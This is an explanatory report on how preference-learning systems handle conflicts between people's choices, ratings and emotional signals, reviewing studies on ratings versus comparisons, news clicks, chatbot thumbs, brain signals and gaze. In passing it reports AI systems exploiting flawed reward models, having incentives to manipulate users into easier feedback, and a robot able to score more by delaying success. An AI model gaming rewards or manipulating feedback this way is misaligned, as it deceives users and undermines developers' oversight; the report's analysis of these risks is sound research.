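# Disagreement between choices, verbal reports and affect in preference learning

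## What are the channels, and what counts as disagreement between them?

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use human feedback to infer a function scoring outcomes by how much a person wants them. Social media companies use it to order feeds, and AI developers use it to train chatbots. Nobody can fully describe a good feed or a good answer in advance, but people give evidence of what they want when they click, buy, rate, complain, smile or frown. Each kind of evidence is a channel, and the channels often conflict. For example, the same person may watch a video to the end and then give it one star. A system that learns from that person has to handle the conflict somehow, even if its designers never considered it.

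Chatbot training is the best-known use. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In one of their examples, a person picks between two models' answers to a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the person picks the second answer. The developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives higher scores to the kinds of answers people pick, and then trains the chatbot further to give answers that score well. This training uses the reward model's scores in place of the person's judgment, so the reward model's mistakes carry over to the chatbot. A chatbot trained heavily on a flawed reward model may even learn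 to exploit the flaws.

Fitting the scores requires an assumption about how wants turn into picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of picking answer A over answer B depend only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the person picks A half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. A likelihood model is an assumption like this about how probable each piece of feedback is, given what the person wants. If the model is wrong about how people produce their feedback, it is misspecified. The formula also doesn't set a zero point, because adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Picks between pairs therefore give information about the order of the answers and the distance between their scores, but not about whether an answer is good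 in absolute terms.

### The three kinds of channel

A choice is what a person picks or does, such as a click, a purchase or a selection between two answers. Social media operators, for example, log clicks, watch time and likes and use them to infer what to show next. *Compass* (2026) traces this practice to the economic idea of revealed preferences, which holds that behaviour shows what people want.

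A verbal report is what a person says about an item, in words or through a rating, such as the stars a viewer gives a film. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) use the common term "stated preferences" for what people say they want.

An affect signal is a measured sign of emotional reaction, taken from the face, voice, body or brain, or from the tone of a text. One example is a programmer's curt messages to a coding assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scored the sentiment of developers' prompts and found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with about six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also describes systems that learn from facial reactions, gestures and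 brain signals.

Researchers usually take choices, verbal reports and affect to measure different things. The clearest vocabulary for the differences comes from economics and psychology. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish several senses of "utility". Choices give decision utility, the weight an outcome carries when someone decides. Reports after the event give remembered utility, a person's overall judgment of a past experience. Instant utility is the pleasure or distress of the moment, which researchers can measure through bodily signals or by asking people during the experience.

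Their illustration is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, the left of which gives an electric shock. The patient gasps and pulls back the hand, then forgets, and the next morning has no preference between the toasters. The choices look like indifference, even though the gasp is plain evidence of pain. People with ordinary memories show milder versions of the same split. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues recount, doctors performed colonoscopies on 682 patients and, for half of them, left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before it. The patients given the extra minute had more discomfort in total, but they later judged the procedure as a whole more favourably than the others did.

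None of this shows that feelings are the true measure of what someone wants, since a person can want to read about a war and feel wretched while reading. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to situations where experience is already considered what matters, on the basis of a separate value judgment.

### Awkward cases

A star rating is a verbal report, even though it is entered with a click, because the person judges one item and gives nothing up. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define a rating as a mapping from a single item to a number, for instance from 1 to 10, and a comparison as a mapping from two items to "better", "worse" or "equal". Selecting between two chatbot answers is a comparison and counts as a choice, although nobody has to live with the answer selected. An annotator who picks an answer to teach a model gives what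 Kaufmann and colleagues call explicit feedback, while a reader who clicks a headline out of curiosity gives implicit feedback. This distinction applies across all three kinds of channel.

A written message carries both a verbal report, in what it states, and an affect signal, in its tone. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, show why a learner needs to separate the two. In their game, one player steers a robot that collects coloured shapes, and a second player, who can see what the shapes are worth, sends advice by chat. "Top left would have been better" gets a strongly positive sentiment score, yet it criticises what the first player just did. Their method attaches the positive score to the top-left corner instead of the path the robot took.

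Politeness causes similar trouble. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a language model decide whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result before scoring it. The model is instructed to treat thanks for the effort, sarcasm and hedging as unclear. A comment can also have almost no tone. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) quote a user who asked ChatGPT for an Instagram profile text, marked the result as dissatisfying and typed one word, "SHORTER". The word is an instruction, and a reader could only guess at the feeling behind it. Saito and colleagues point out that satisfaction depends on whether the response met the person's needs, so it is more than positive sentiment. A sentiment score computed from a comment also uses the same words as the verbal report, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between, say, a comment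 and a heart rate.

Most ratings are of something the person has already tried, but a verbal report can also be a forecast. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studies a prompt for members of the film site MovieLens to predict their reaction to a film they have not yet seen. If the forecast and the later reaction differ, the person may simply have guessed wrong.

### What counts as disagreement

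Two channels disagree when they rank the same two items in opposite orders for the same person. Their signals must first take a comparable form, such as an ordering, because raw signals can rarely conflict. For example, a four-star rating and ninety seconds of watching are different quantities, so neither contradicts the other.

Ratings are simple to turn into an ordering. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, treat a response rated 5 as ranked above a response rated 4, then check whether annotators who see the two side by side pick the higher-rated one. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both score and compare the same Chinese paintings. They then built two full rankings for each expert, one from the scores and one from the comparisons, using Elo, the points system used in chess, for the comparisons. An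 affect signal needs one more step, since someone must first decide that a broader smile or a calmer pulse means "better".

The definition excludes cases in which one channel shows a preference and the other shows indifference, which greatly lowers the measured rate of disagreement. Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and picks were consistent in only 40.6% of 500 human comparisons, but they count a tie in one channel and a preference in the other as inconsistent. Such cases made up 45% of the comparisons, while the two channels pointed in opposite directions in about 14%. The study used several annotators, so some of that 14% may reflect differences between people rather than inconsistency within one person.

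Ties often come from the measuring instrument. The experts in the painting study scored 50 paintings per category on a five-point scale, so at least 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs must have equal scores on any one criterion, however finely an expert distinguishes the paintings. With such a tie, the learner can keep the order from the other channel, whereas a reversal is a conflict it has to deal with. But a tie can also reflect real disagreement. With the toasters, the patient's choices showed no preference exactly where the difference in experience was greatest.

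Another obstacle is that ordinary data often lacks one of the two orderings. People rate what they chose to watch, as *You Know What You Will Like* notes, and they choose what they expect to like. The log then contains a choice between two films but a rating for only one. A low rating for the chosen film suggests a conflict, but the person might have liked the other film even less.

### Alice, the toast and the cake

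Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give a simple example of the problem. Alice says that she wants the healthy avocado toast, but she almost always chooses the cake. A learner that relies on her words may confidently conclude that she prefers toast, while one that relies on her behaviour may be equally confident that she prefers cake. At least one of these conclusions is wrong, and a separate formal treatment addresses what to believe in that case.

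Several explanations fit these facts. One is noise, meaning careless answers and slips of the finger. Noise can produce a lot of conflict. If both of a person's channels followed the Bradley–Terry formula with the same underlying scores and independent errors, they would point in opposite directions 39% of the time at a score gap of 1, and 9% of the time at a gap of 3. But noise explains Alice's case poorly, because her choices go the same way nearly every time.

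Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two others. Alice may want to eat healthily but give in to the cake in moments of weakness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models this weakness of will with an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. It compares online content to a bowl of chips at a party, since people can consume more than they would like, and a platform can raise their consumption while leaving them worse off. Or Alice may be saying "toast" only to impress her friends. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, and Kim and colleagues tried to reduce it by asking participants to arrange a news feed for a fictional person instead of themselves.

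She may also have changed her mind. If she chose the cakes last year and made the remark this morning, the two may not conflict, because each may reflect what she wanted at the time. People learn to like coffee and chilli peppers, and the pleasure of a food fades during a single meal.

Alternatively, Alice may have no settled preference, meaning one that stays the same across time, wording and order of presentation. She might think of health when asked what she would like to eat, but of taste when shown the counter. Bansal and colleagues found something similar among their annotators. Those who compared two responses favoured one for its density, but the same response lost marks for being dense in separate ratings. The researchers also found that responses with conflicting feedback were closer in perceived quality than responses with consistent feedback.

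Finally, somebody or something may have influenced her. For example, a delivery app may put cake at the top of the screen every afternoon. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues explained their own gap this way, saying that they wanted quality but the feed's ranking favoured engagement. The learning system can also be the influence. Kaufmann and colleagues report from the debate over these methods that training may give a system an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

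### Three responses

Pooling combines all channels into one estimate, by averaging or by Bayesian inference. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, uses Bayesian inference to learn a single reward function from multiple types of feedback, each with its own likelihood model. Pooling works well when noise causes the disagreement, because independent errors tend to cancel as evidence accumulates. It can handle other causes of disagreement only to the extent that the likelihood models describe them.

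A priority rule lets one channel overrule another when they conflict. It is appropriate when one channel is reliable and the other is distorted or out of date. Which channel should take priority depends on why they conflict. Alice's words should take priority if she is weak-willed, her choices if she is showing off, and the newer evidence if she has changed her mind. The record of one remark and many cakes is consistent with all three explanations.

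A system that flags a conflict treats it as evidence about what caused it, and checks before learning anything from the feedback. This suits cases where the person's preference is unsettled or has been influenced from outside, because there may be no answer in either channel that the learner could adopt. It also suits a learner that cannot tell which explanation applies. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have such a learner go back to being uncertain about what Alice wants, and an assistant in that state could ask her before ordering lunch.

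## How often do a person's choices and statements disagree?

The best-known figure, about 59% from Bansal and colleagues' study of ratings and side-by-side picks, greatly overstates how often people contradict themselves. About three-quarters of those disagreements involve a tie, and different people gave the ratings and made the picks. Newer studies of paintings, news, films and chatbots avoid some of these problems but have others. When the choice and the statement each favour one of two items, they favour opposite items about a third of the time or less in the available studies, and a person who answers the same question twice can differ from their first answer almost as often.

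### Ratings and side-by-side picks

Bansal and colleagues used answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model. Some annotators scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Others saw two answers to the same question and picked the better one or called them equal. Four annotators judged each item, and the researchers combined the verdicts of three. The table gives the results for 500 pairs of answers, with the individual scores converted into rankings.

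| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 better | Comparison: answer 2 better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Ratings: answer 1 better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: answer 2 better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The two methods gave the same verdict in 40.6% of pairs and opposite verdicts in 14.2%. In the other 45%, one method gave a tie and the other favoured an answer. Both methods favoured an answer in only 41.5% of pairs, so a learner that discards ties would get opposite verdicts in about 34% of the pairs it keeps.

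Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did, partly because the annotators were generous. About 80% of their scores were above 4, so most answers received a 5, 6 or 7. An annotator may still prefer one of two answers that they scored the same. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5, acting as the judge, often gave two answers the same score when one was better by the study's reference standard. When GPT-5 compared 3,662 such pairs directly, it nearly always picked an answer, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

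But a comparison can also produce a preference where almost none exists. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two smaller OpenAI models. Their average scores for two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The models still picked winners when comparing the answers, and where the scores were nearly equal, they often picked a different winner when asked again. If people behave similarly, the 45% of pairs with a single tie include both hidden preferences and arbitrary picks.

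### Correcting for chance

Two methods that had nothing to do with each other would still agree sometimes. With the totals in the table, both would say "equal" in 12.6% of pairs (40.8% × 30.9%), both would favour answer 1 in 9.3%, and both would favour answer 2 in 11.1%. Chance agreement is therefore about 33%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

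A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Here kappa is (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331), or about 0.11, which is very low. For pairs where both methods favoured an answer, observed agreement is 66% and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa rises to about 0.32.

The 41% agreement is thus less impressive than it looks. Knowing two answers' ratings helped only a little in predicting how they would compare. Weakly related signals pose a different problem for a learner than signals that strongly conflict.

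### Different people gave the ratings and the picks

Bansal and colleagues recruited 26 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had 13 rate answers and the other 13 compare answers. The table therefore compares two groups of people. Zhao and colleagues later mistakenly cited the result as disagreement within the same annotators.

Differences in taste alone can produce reversals at this rate. Suppose that on every pair 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, and that everyone is consistent. A panel of three people will have a majority for A 78% of the time. If one such panel rates the answers and another compares them, the two panels will reach opposite verdicts 34% of the time (2 × 0.78 × 0.22), which matches the rate in the table.

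Bansal and colleagues' data suggest that differences between people matter a great deal. They checked how well one person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others who did the same task, giving full credit for the same verdict and half credit when only one side said "equal". The match was 62.7%. The same scoring rule gives 63.1% for the table above, so ratings matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched those of three others. The method may still matter, because the table compares two panels. A panel of three is less erratic than one person, so two panels should agree more often than a panel and an individual.

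Bansal and colleagues also collected a second set of 1-to-7 ratings, this time showing annotators both answers together. The new ratings were inconsistent with the original ones in 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same figure as for ratings against comparisons. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers side by side, but ordinary unreliability in people's ratings would also explain the inconsistency.

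Ratings and comparisons can disagree even without differences in taste between judges, at least when one language model does both. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated and compared the answers in about 42,000 pairs, and the two methods gave the same verdict in 42% of them, which is slightly better than chance (kappa was about 0.06). They favoured opposite answers in only 8.9% of all pairs, but in 38% of the pairs where both methods favoured an answer. Part of the inconsistency comes from the procedure, because the researchers recorded a comparison as "equal" whenever the model changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers.

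### Does the choice of method change what a system learns?

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the inconsistency affects training. They fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another to its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

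When people judged by comparing, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with a reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with one trained on comparisons. When people judged by rating, the reward model trained on ratings helped more, raising Alpaca's win rate by 5 points, compared with 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favours the system trained on the same kind of feedback.

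The evidence for this is much stronger for comparisons than for ratings. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points. When they rated answers, the gap between the two models was only 0.7 points, or about four of the 553 instructions. The result is still a warning for developers, because a system can look much better when they test it with the kind of feedback they used to train it.

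### The same experts on both sides

The painting study by Zhao and colleagues fixes the main flaw in this design, since the same 15 experts scored and compared the same paintings. They scored everything first, rested for two days and then made the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's scores into verdicts on pairs and measured agreement between experts with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. Kappa was 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for the verdicts derived from scores.

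Ratings were therefore somewhat noisier than comparisons, even among specialists with a detailed scoring guide. The experts also used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave a 1 or 5, the extreme scores, 10% of the time while another did so 81% of the time. These habits affect averages over several people, though not the order in which one person ranks the paintings, because whoever uses the extremes most has the most influence on the average. Bansal and colleagues' combined ratings have the same weakness.

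These kappas measure agreement between experts, not how often an expert's scores contradict that same expert's comparisons. Someone could calculate that rate from the individual scores and comparisons, all of which Zhao and colleagues plan to release.

### Stated interests and clicks

Readers of a news app choose what to read, whereas annotators judge what researchers give them. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed the logs of a mobile news app from January to June 2026. For 698 users, Park compared the news categories each user had selected as interesting with the three that user clicked most.

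For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But Park found an average overlap of only 0.23 between stated interests and top clicked categories, measured by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.2, the score of a user who states three interests and clicks mostly on three categories, with one category in common.

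Both numbers are hard to interpret alone. A single category received 69% of all clicks, so a user who had selected it would probably count as a match regardless of their other interests. When Park shuffled the stated interests among users, the top clicked category still matched for 61.5% of them. Users' own stated interests matched only about 16 percentage points more often. The overlap index can be low even when clicks and statements don't conflict. For example, a user who selects ten categories and clicks on three of them gets an index of 0.3, even though every click fits a stated interest. Shuffling the interests lowered the average overlap from 0.23 to 0.16, so the statements did provide some information about what users clicked.

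Small numbers of clicks also make the mismatch look worse. Among users with at least five clicks, the average overlap was 0.30. The third of users with the greatest mismatch had a median of two clicks in six months, which is too few to show what someone usually reads. The third with the least mismatch had a median of eight.

Park thinks stated interests capture a person's main orientation, while clicks also reflect the variety of their reading and their situation, so the mismatch does not mean the user profiles failed. The logs give this some support. About 65% of clicks came through headline sections, which show prominent stories from many categories, and these clicks fitted the profiles less well than clicks made by browsing a category. A reader can list science as an interest and also open a headline about an earthquake without contradicting their profile.

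The study also cannot establish reversals in the strict sense, because the logs contain no case in which a user said they preferred science to sport and then chose a sports story over a science story. A click shows that someone opened an article, but not that they read it. The app keeps only the current version of each profile, so some users' stated interests may be more recent than their clicks.

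### Thumbs and what chatbot users do next

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and such a rating is a simple verbal report. Users also react through what they do next, for instance by asking the same thing again. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of reaction in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant. It found only 65 dislikes, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, which together make about 230 for every dislike.

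Hong and colleagues identified repeats and rephrasings by the similarity of wording between consecutive messages, with a language model as a further check. A user may repeat a request because the answer was bad or because they want another poem, so this behaviour is not clear evidence of dissatisfaction that users fail to report. The researchers acknowledge that behaviour is ambiguous, giving the example of sharing an answer, which may express approval or be a way to complain about it.

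Even careful readers find it hard to tell from a conversation how the user felt. Hong and colleagues showed each of three customer-service professionals 50 conversations, half with positive and half with negative feedback from the user, and asked them to judge which was which. They were right 68%, 74% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The counts also do not give a rate of disagreement. That would require answers with both a thumb and a behavioural signal, and there can be very few of these. Even if a repeat or rephrasing had followed every one of the 65 dislikes, more than 99% of the repeats and rephrasings would have followed answers without a dislike.

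Users give much more feedback in their next message than through feedback buttons. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and marked each message that contained feedback on the previous answer. They counted praise, complaints, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing information. In a random sample of 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot use, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. Most of the feedback was negative.

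These rates are high partly because satisfied users can simply leave, so later messages come disproportionately from people who still need something. The definition is also broad enough to include a user who asks for labels on a chart but may otherwise be happy with it. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.74 for sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback. That is good agreement, but the labels of individual messages can still be disputed.

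Automatic detection was much worse. When Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in full conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked contained none. A study that relied on such a detector would count many of the detector's errors as conflicts within the user. Even sincere praise can mislead a learner. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for complying with harmful requests.

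### Why rare thumbs distort the comparison

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are rare in more than one assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* examined a developer chat tool in which users gave one on about 0.6% of turns. Hong and colleagues point out that pressing the button does almost nothing to help the user finish a task.

The rarity of thumbs ratings matters more because users are selective about when they give them. Participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) readily used thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers, but some looked for a way to report potentially harmful answers and technical faults instead. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot already in public use, describes users who skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it once they get a concrete answer. They also tend to press it at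 the end of a conversation, during the exchange of pleasantries. The balance of positive and negative thumbs differed between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation.

Ratings can seem to contradict behaviour when dissatisfied users rate answers more often than satisfied users do. Suppose, hypothetically, that users are satisfied with 8,000 of 10,000 answers, and that one satisfied user in 200 presses thumbs-up while one dissatisfied user in 20 presses thumbs-down. The log will contain 40 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so 71% of the ratings are negative although 80% of the answers were satisfactory. If most users also carry on happily with their work, their behaviour will seem to contradict the ratings, even though everyone who rated an answer did so honestly and no individual was inconsistent.

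Rare signals can still be useful in aggregate. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that heart reactions to chatbot answers were sparse but correlated with whether users came back. In a small study, *CharacterFlywheel* found that predicted thumbs-up and the main reward model gave similar results when comparing whole versions of the chatbot. The two signals could still disagree about individual answers. The developers decided against training directly on predicted thumbs because the chatbot could learn to exploit their biases.

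### What a fair measurement needs

A fair measurement needs two channels from the same person about the same items. The film study *You Know What You Will Like* comes close to this design, but both of its channels are verbal reports. It compares a member's forecast for an unseen film with the same member's later rating of it. Among members who later gave different ratings to at least two films, the forecasts put a pair of films in the right order 72% of the time on average, with half credit for ties.

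Even here, matched data was hard to get. Members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered, and only 551 of 26,020 predictions had a usable later rating. The researchers also had to exclude ratings that members entered within a day of the prediction. Most of these came within half an hour, too soon for anyone to have watched the film, so they were probably corrections. The site's two logs also used different time zones, so without an adjustment, a rating given shortly after a prediction would have seemed to come before it.

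The results also need a correction for chance, which makes quite different studies easier to compare. The last column of the table below shows the kappa value for each result.

| Comparison | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and picks of chatbot answers, ties included | 41% | 33% | 0.11 |
| Ratings and picks of chatbot answers, ties excluded | 66% | 50% | 0.32 |
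| Most-clicked news category among stated interests | 77% | 62% | 0.41 |
| Predicted and later order of two films | 72% | 50% | 0.43 |

The raw figures for news and for chatbot answers with ties differ by 36 points, but much of that gap comes from different chance levels and the treatment of ties. Even the corrected figures are only roughly comparable, because the tasks differ and the chatbot study used separate groups of people.

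A measurement also needs to establish how often people's choices, and their statements, change when the same question is repeated. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier picks. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), an annotator scored the same answer 63 on one occasion and 85 on another. The painting experts were more consistent, giving the same verdict on 78% to 93% of repeated pairs.

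These repeat rates set a limit on how well two channels can agree. Suppose a person has a definite preference and each pick matches it with probability q. Two picks agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². A repeat rate of 68% corresponds to q = 0.8. If the same person's ratings are equally reliable and the errors are independent, ratings and picks will also agree 68% of the time. They will reverse each other in the other 32% of cases, even though there is only one underlying preference. More generally, if the two channels repeat themselves at rates a and b, the highest agreement to expect between them is

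½ + ½ √((2a − 1)(2b − 1))

The limit on agreement is about 77% when the repeat rates are 68% and 90%, and 90% when both rates are 90%. A reversal rate of 34% would therefore be unremarkable in someone whose answers change as often as those of the ten returning participants. In someone as consistent as the painting experts, it would be strong evidence that the channels measure different things.

The delay between repeats also affects how consistent people appear. The painting experts could see a pair again after only ten others, so they may have remembered their earlier answer and appeared more consistent than they were. MovieLens members who rated a film twice did so a median of three years apart, so their tastes may have changed. The baseline should use the same delay as the comparison between channels. For example, to compare a click made today with a rating given next month, researchers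 would need to know how much ratings change over a month.

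## What do facial, bodily and sentiment signals add, and when do they contradict the person?

Affect signals give a learner feedback when a person neither chooses nor speaks. In recent experiments, brain recordings helped a simulated robot learn a task, and mouse movements and gaze helped predict which chatbot answer a person preferred. But these signals are a poor basis for contradicting someone. Bodily reactions correlate only modestly with what people say they feel, and the software that interprets them makes frequent errors, which can look exactly like conflicts within the person.

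### From a brain signal to a reward

An error-related potential is an electrical response the brain produces when a person notices a mistake, whether or not they say anything. Electrodes on the scalp can record it using electroencephalography (EEG). In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles to a goal. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) trained a similar arm and tested how much influence the brain signal should have.

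Both teams used recordings that Ehrlich and Cheng published in 2019, in which 12 people watched a real robot that sometimes acted against their expectations. The teams cut the recordings into short windows, each starting when the participant saw what the robot did. A window counts as an "error" if the robot actually made an error in that trial.

A small neural network, the decoder, learns to tell error windows from the rest. For each participant, Kim, Shin and Lee trained it only on the other eleven people's recordings. They report that it was right 70% to 90% of the time for most participants, but barely better than chance for some.

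For each new window, the decoder gives a probability p that the person perceived an error. Kim, Shin and Jang turn this into a reward by subtracting it from 0.5, then multiply by a weight α and add the result to the ordinary reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

With a weight of 0.3, the robot arm loses 0.12 points for a move if the decoder's estimated probability of error, p, is 0.9, and gains 0.09 if p is 0.2. An uninformative estimate of p = 0.5 adds nothing. Kim, Shin and Lee use 1 − p instead, so even an obvious error earns slightly more than zero. This difference is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long. But if an attempt ends when the robot succeeds, the robot can collect more points by delaying success.

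The brain signal is useful because the task reward is sparse. The arm gets points only for success and loses them only for collisions, so most of its moves bring no feedback. Even an unreliable decoder can provide feedback on those moves. If a decoder answers only "error" or "no error" and is right 80% of the time, good moves still earn more than bad ones on average, and the difference is 60% of what a perfect decoder would give. At 70% accuracy, it is 40%. This works only if the mistakes are random, because a decoder that mistook every fast movement for an error would teach the arm to move slowly.

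### How much did the brain signal help?

Kim, Shin and Jang compared five weights against the sparse reward alone. Success here means the share of attempts in which the arm completed the task.

| Weight of brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

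The best weight, 0.3, raised success by 15 percentage points, but at a weight of 0.5 the arm performed worse than with no brain signal. The researchers think a high weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious, which would also explain why it collided least. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so the ranking of neighbouring weights is unreliable. Choosing the best of five weights after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the gain.

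Kim, Shin and Lee found a larger effect. In the last third of training, their arm succeeded 39% of the time with the brain signal and never with the sparse reward alone. It succeeded 54% of the time with a hand-designed reward that also gave points for staying close to an ideal path. Of the three weights they tried (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), the highest worked best. A weight that works well in one set-up can therefore work badly in another, even with the same recordings.

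The most important limitation is that nobody watched either simulated arm. Both teams replayed the 2019 recordings during training, so the brain responses were to a different robot. Neither paper explains how the researchers matched the recordings to the arm's moves. If they played an error window whenever the simulation registered a bad move, the brain signal was a noisy copy of the simulation's error label, and the results show how much decoder noise a robot can tolerate. If they played the windows regardless of what the arm did, the signal contained no information about its behaviour, and the gain must have another cause. In both cases, the participants had no opinion of the arm's path for the signal to reveal or contradict.

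### Gaze and mouse movements

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded online workers as they questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. A webcam tracked the workers' gaze, and the website logged their mouse movements ten times a second. After filtering out poor data, the researchers had 1,336 questions from 59 people. In 695 cases, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

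Reward models that used only the text predicted these preferences 55% of the time, barely above chance, perhaps because the answers came from strong chatbots and rarely contained obvious errors. A model that also used gaze and mouse data reached 64%. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test cases. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

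Mouse movements contributed more than gaze, mainly because people have to scroll through long answers. Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone improved the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions without gaze data improved it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, which the researchers attribute to the model overfitting to noise in the webcam data. The workers' own stated preferences improved the score by only 0.11. This doesn't show that behaviour reveals preferences better than people's own statements do, because only the predictions came with confidence levels, which allowed a training method that emphasises clear cases.

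Gaze and mouse movements also show attention rather than emotion. People tend to finish reading an answer they like, but they may also linger on one that confuses them. Because Chang and colleagues trained their model to reproduce stated preferences, any difference between behaviour and statement counts as a model error. The model was wrong in 36% of comparisons, and the data cannot show when the worker's attention really went to the rejected answer and when the model misclassified the worker's behaviour.

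Some "gaze" data is predicted by software rather than recorded from the user. The software used in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) predicts from a text how long readers will look at each word. Spreading this predicted attention over neighbouring words, as human vision does, raised one reward model's accuracy from 69% to 75%. The comparison model also used predicted gaze, but without the spreading, so the gain does not show what gaze adds to text. Predicted gaze may improve a reward model, but it cannot contradict a particular person, because it is the same for everyone who reads a given text.

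### Faces and the tone of messages

Like a brain signal, a smile or a cheerful message can be turned into a reward. Software estimates how positive the reaction is, and training favours outputs that get better reactions. In 2018 Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded people's faces as they looked at computer-generated sketches, then adjusted the generator to produce sketches likely to get more positive expressions. Viewers rated the new sketches more highly. Jaques and colleagues later trained chatbots on signs of approval in conversation, including positive sentiment and laughter.

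Rewards based on emotional reactions suit sketches and small talk, where pleasing the person is much of the goal. They work less well when a good answer is unwelcome or the subject is sad. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a eulogy will probably write sad messages however good the help is. A system rewarded when users sound cheerful could learn to change the subject.

The evidence on what faces reveal is mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* says that a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues concluded that software cannot confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. By two estimates, people scowl in only a minority of angry moments. Barrett put the share at about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), while Pocket's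 *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35%, citing meta-analyses.

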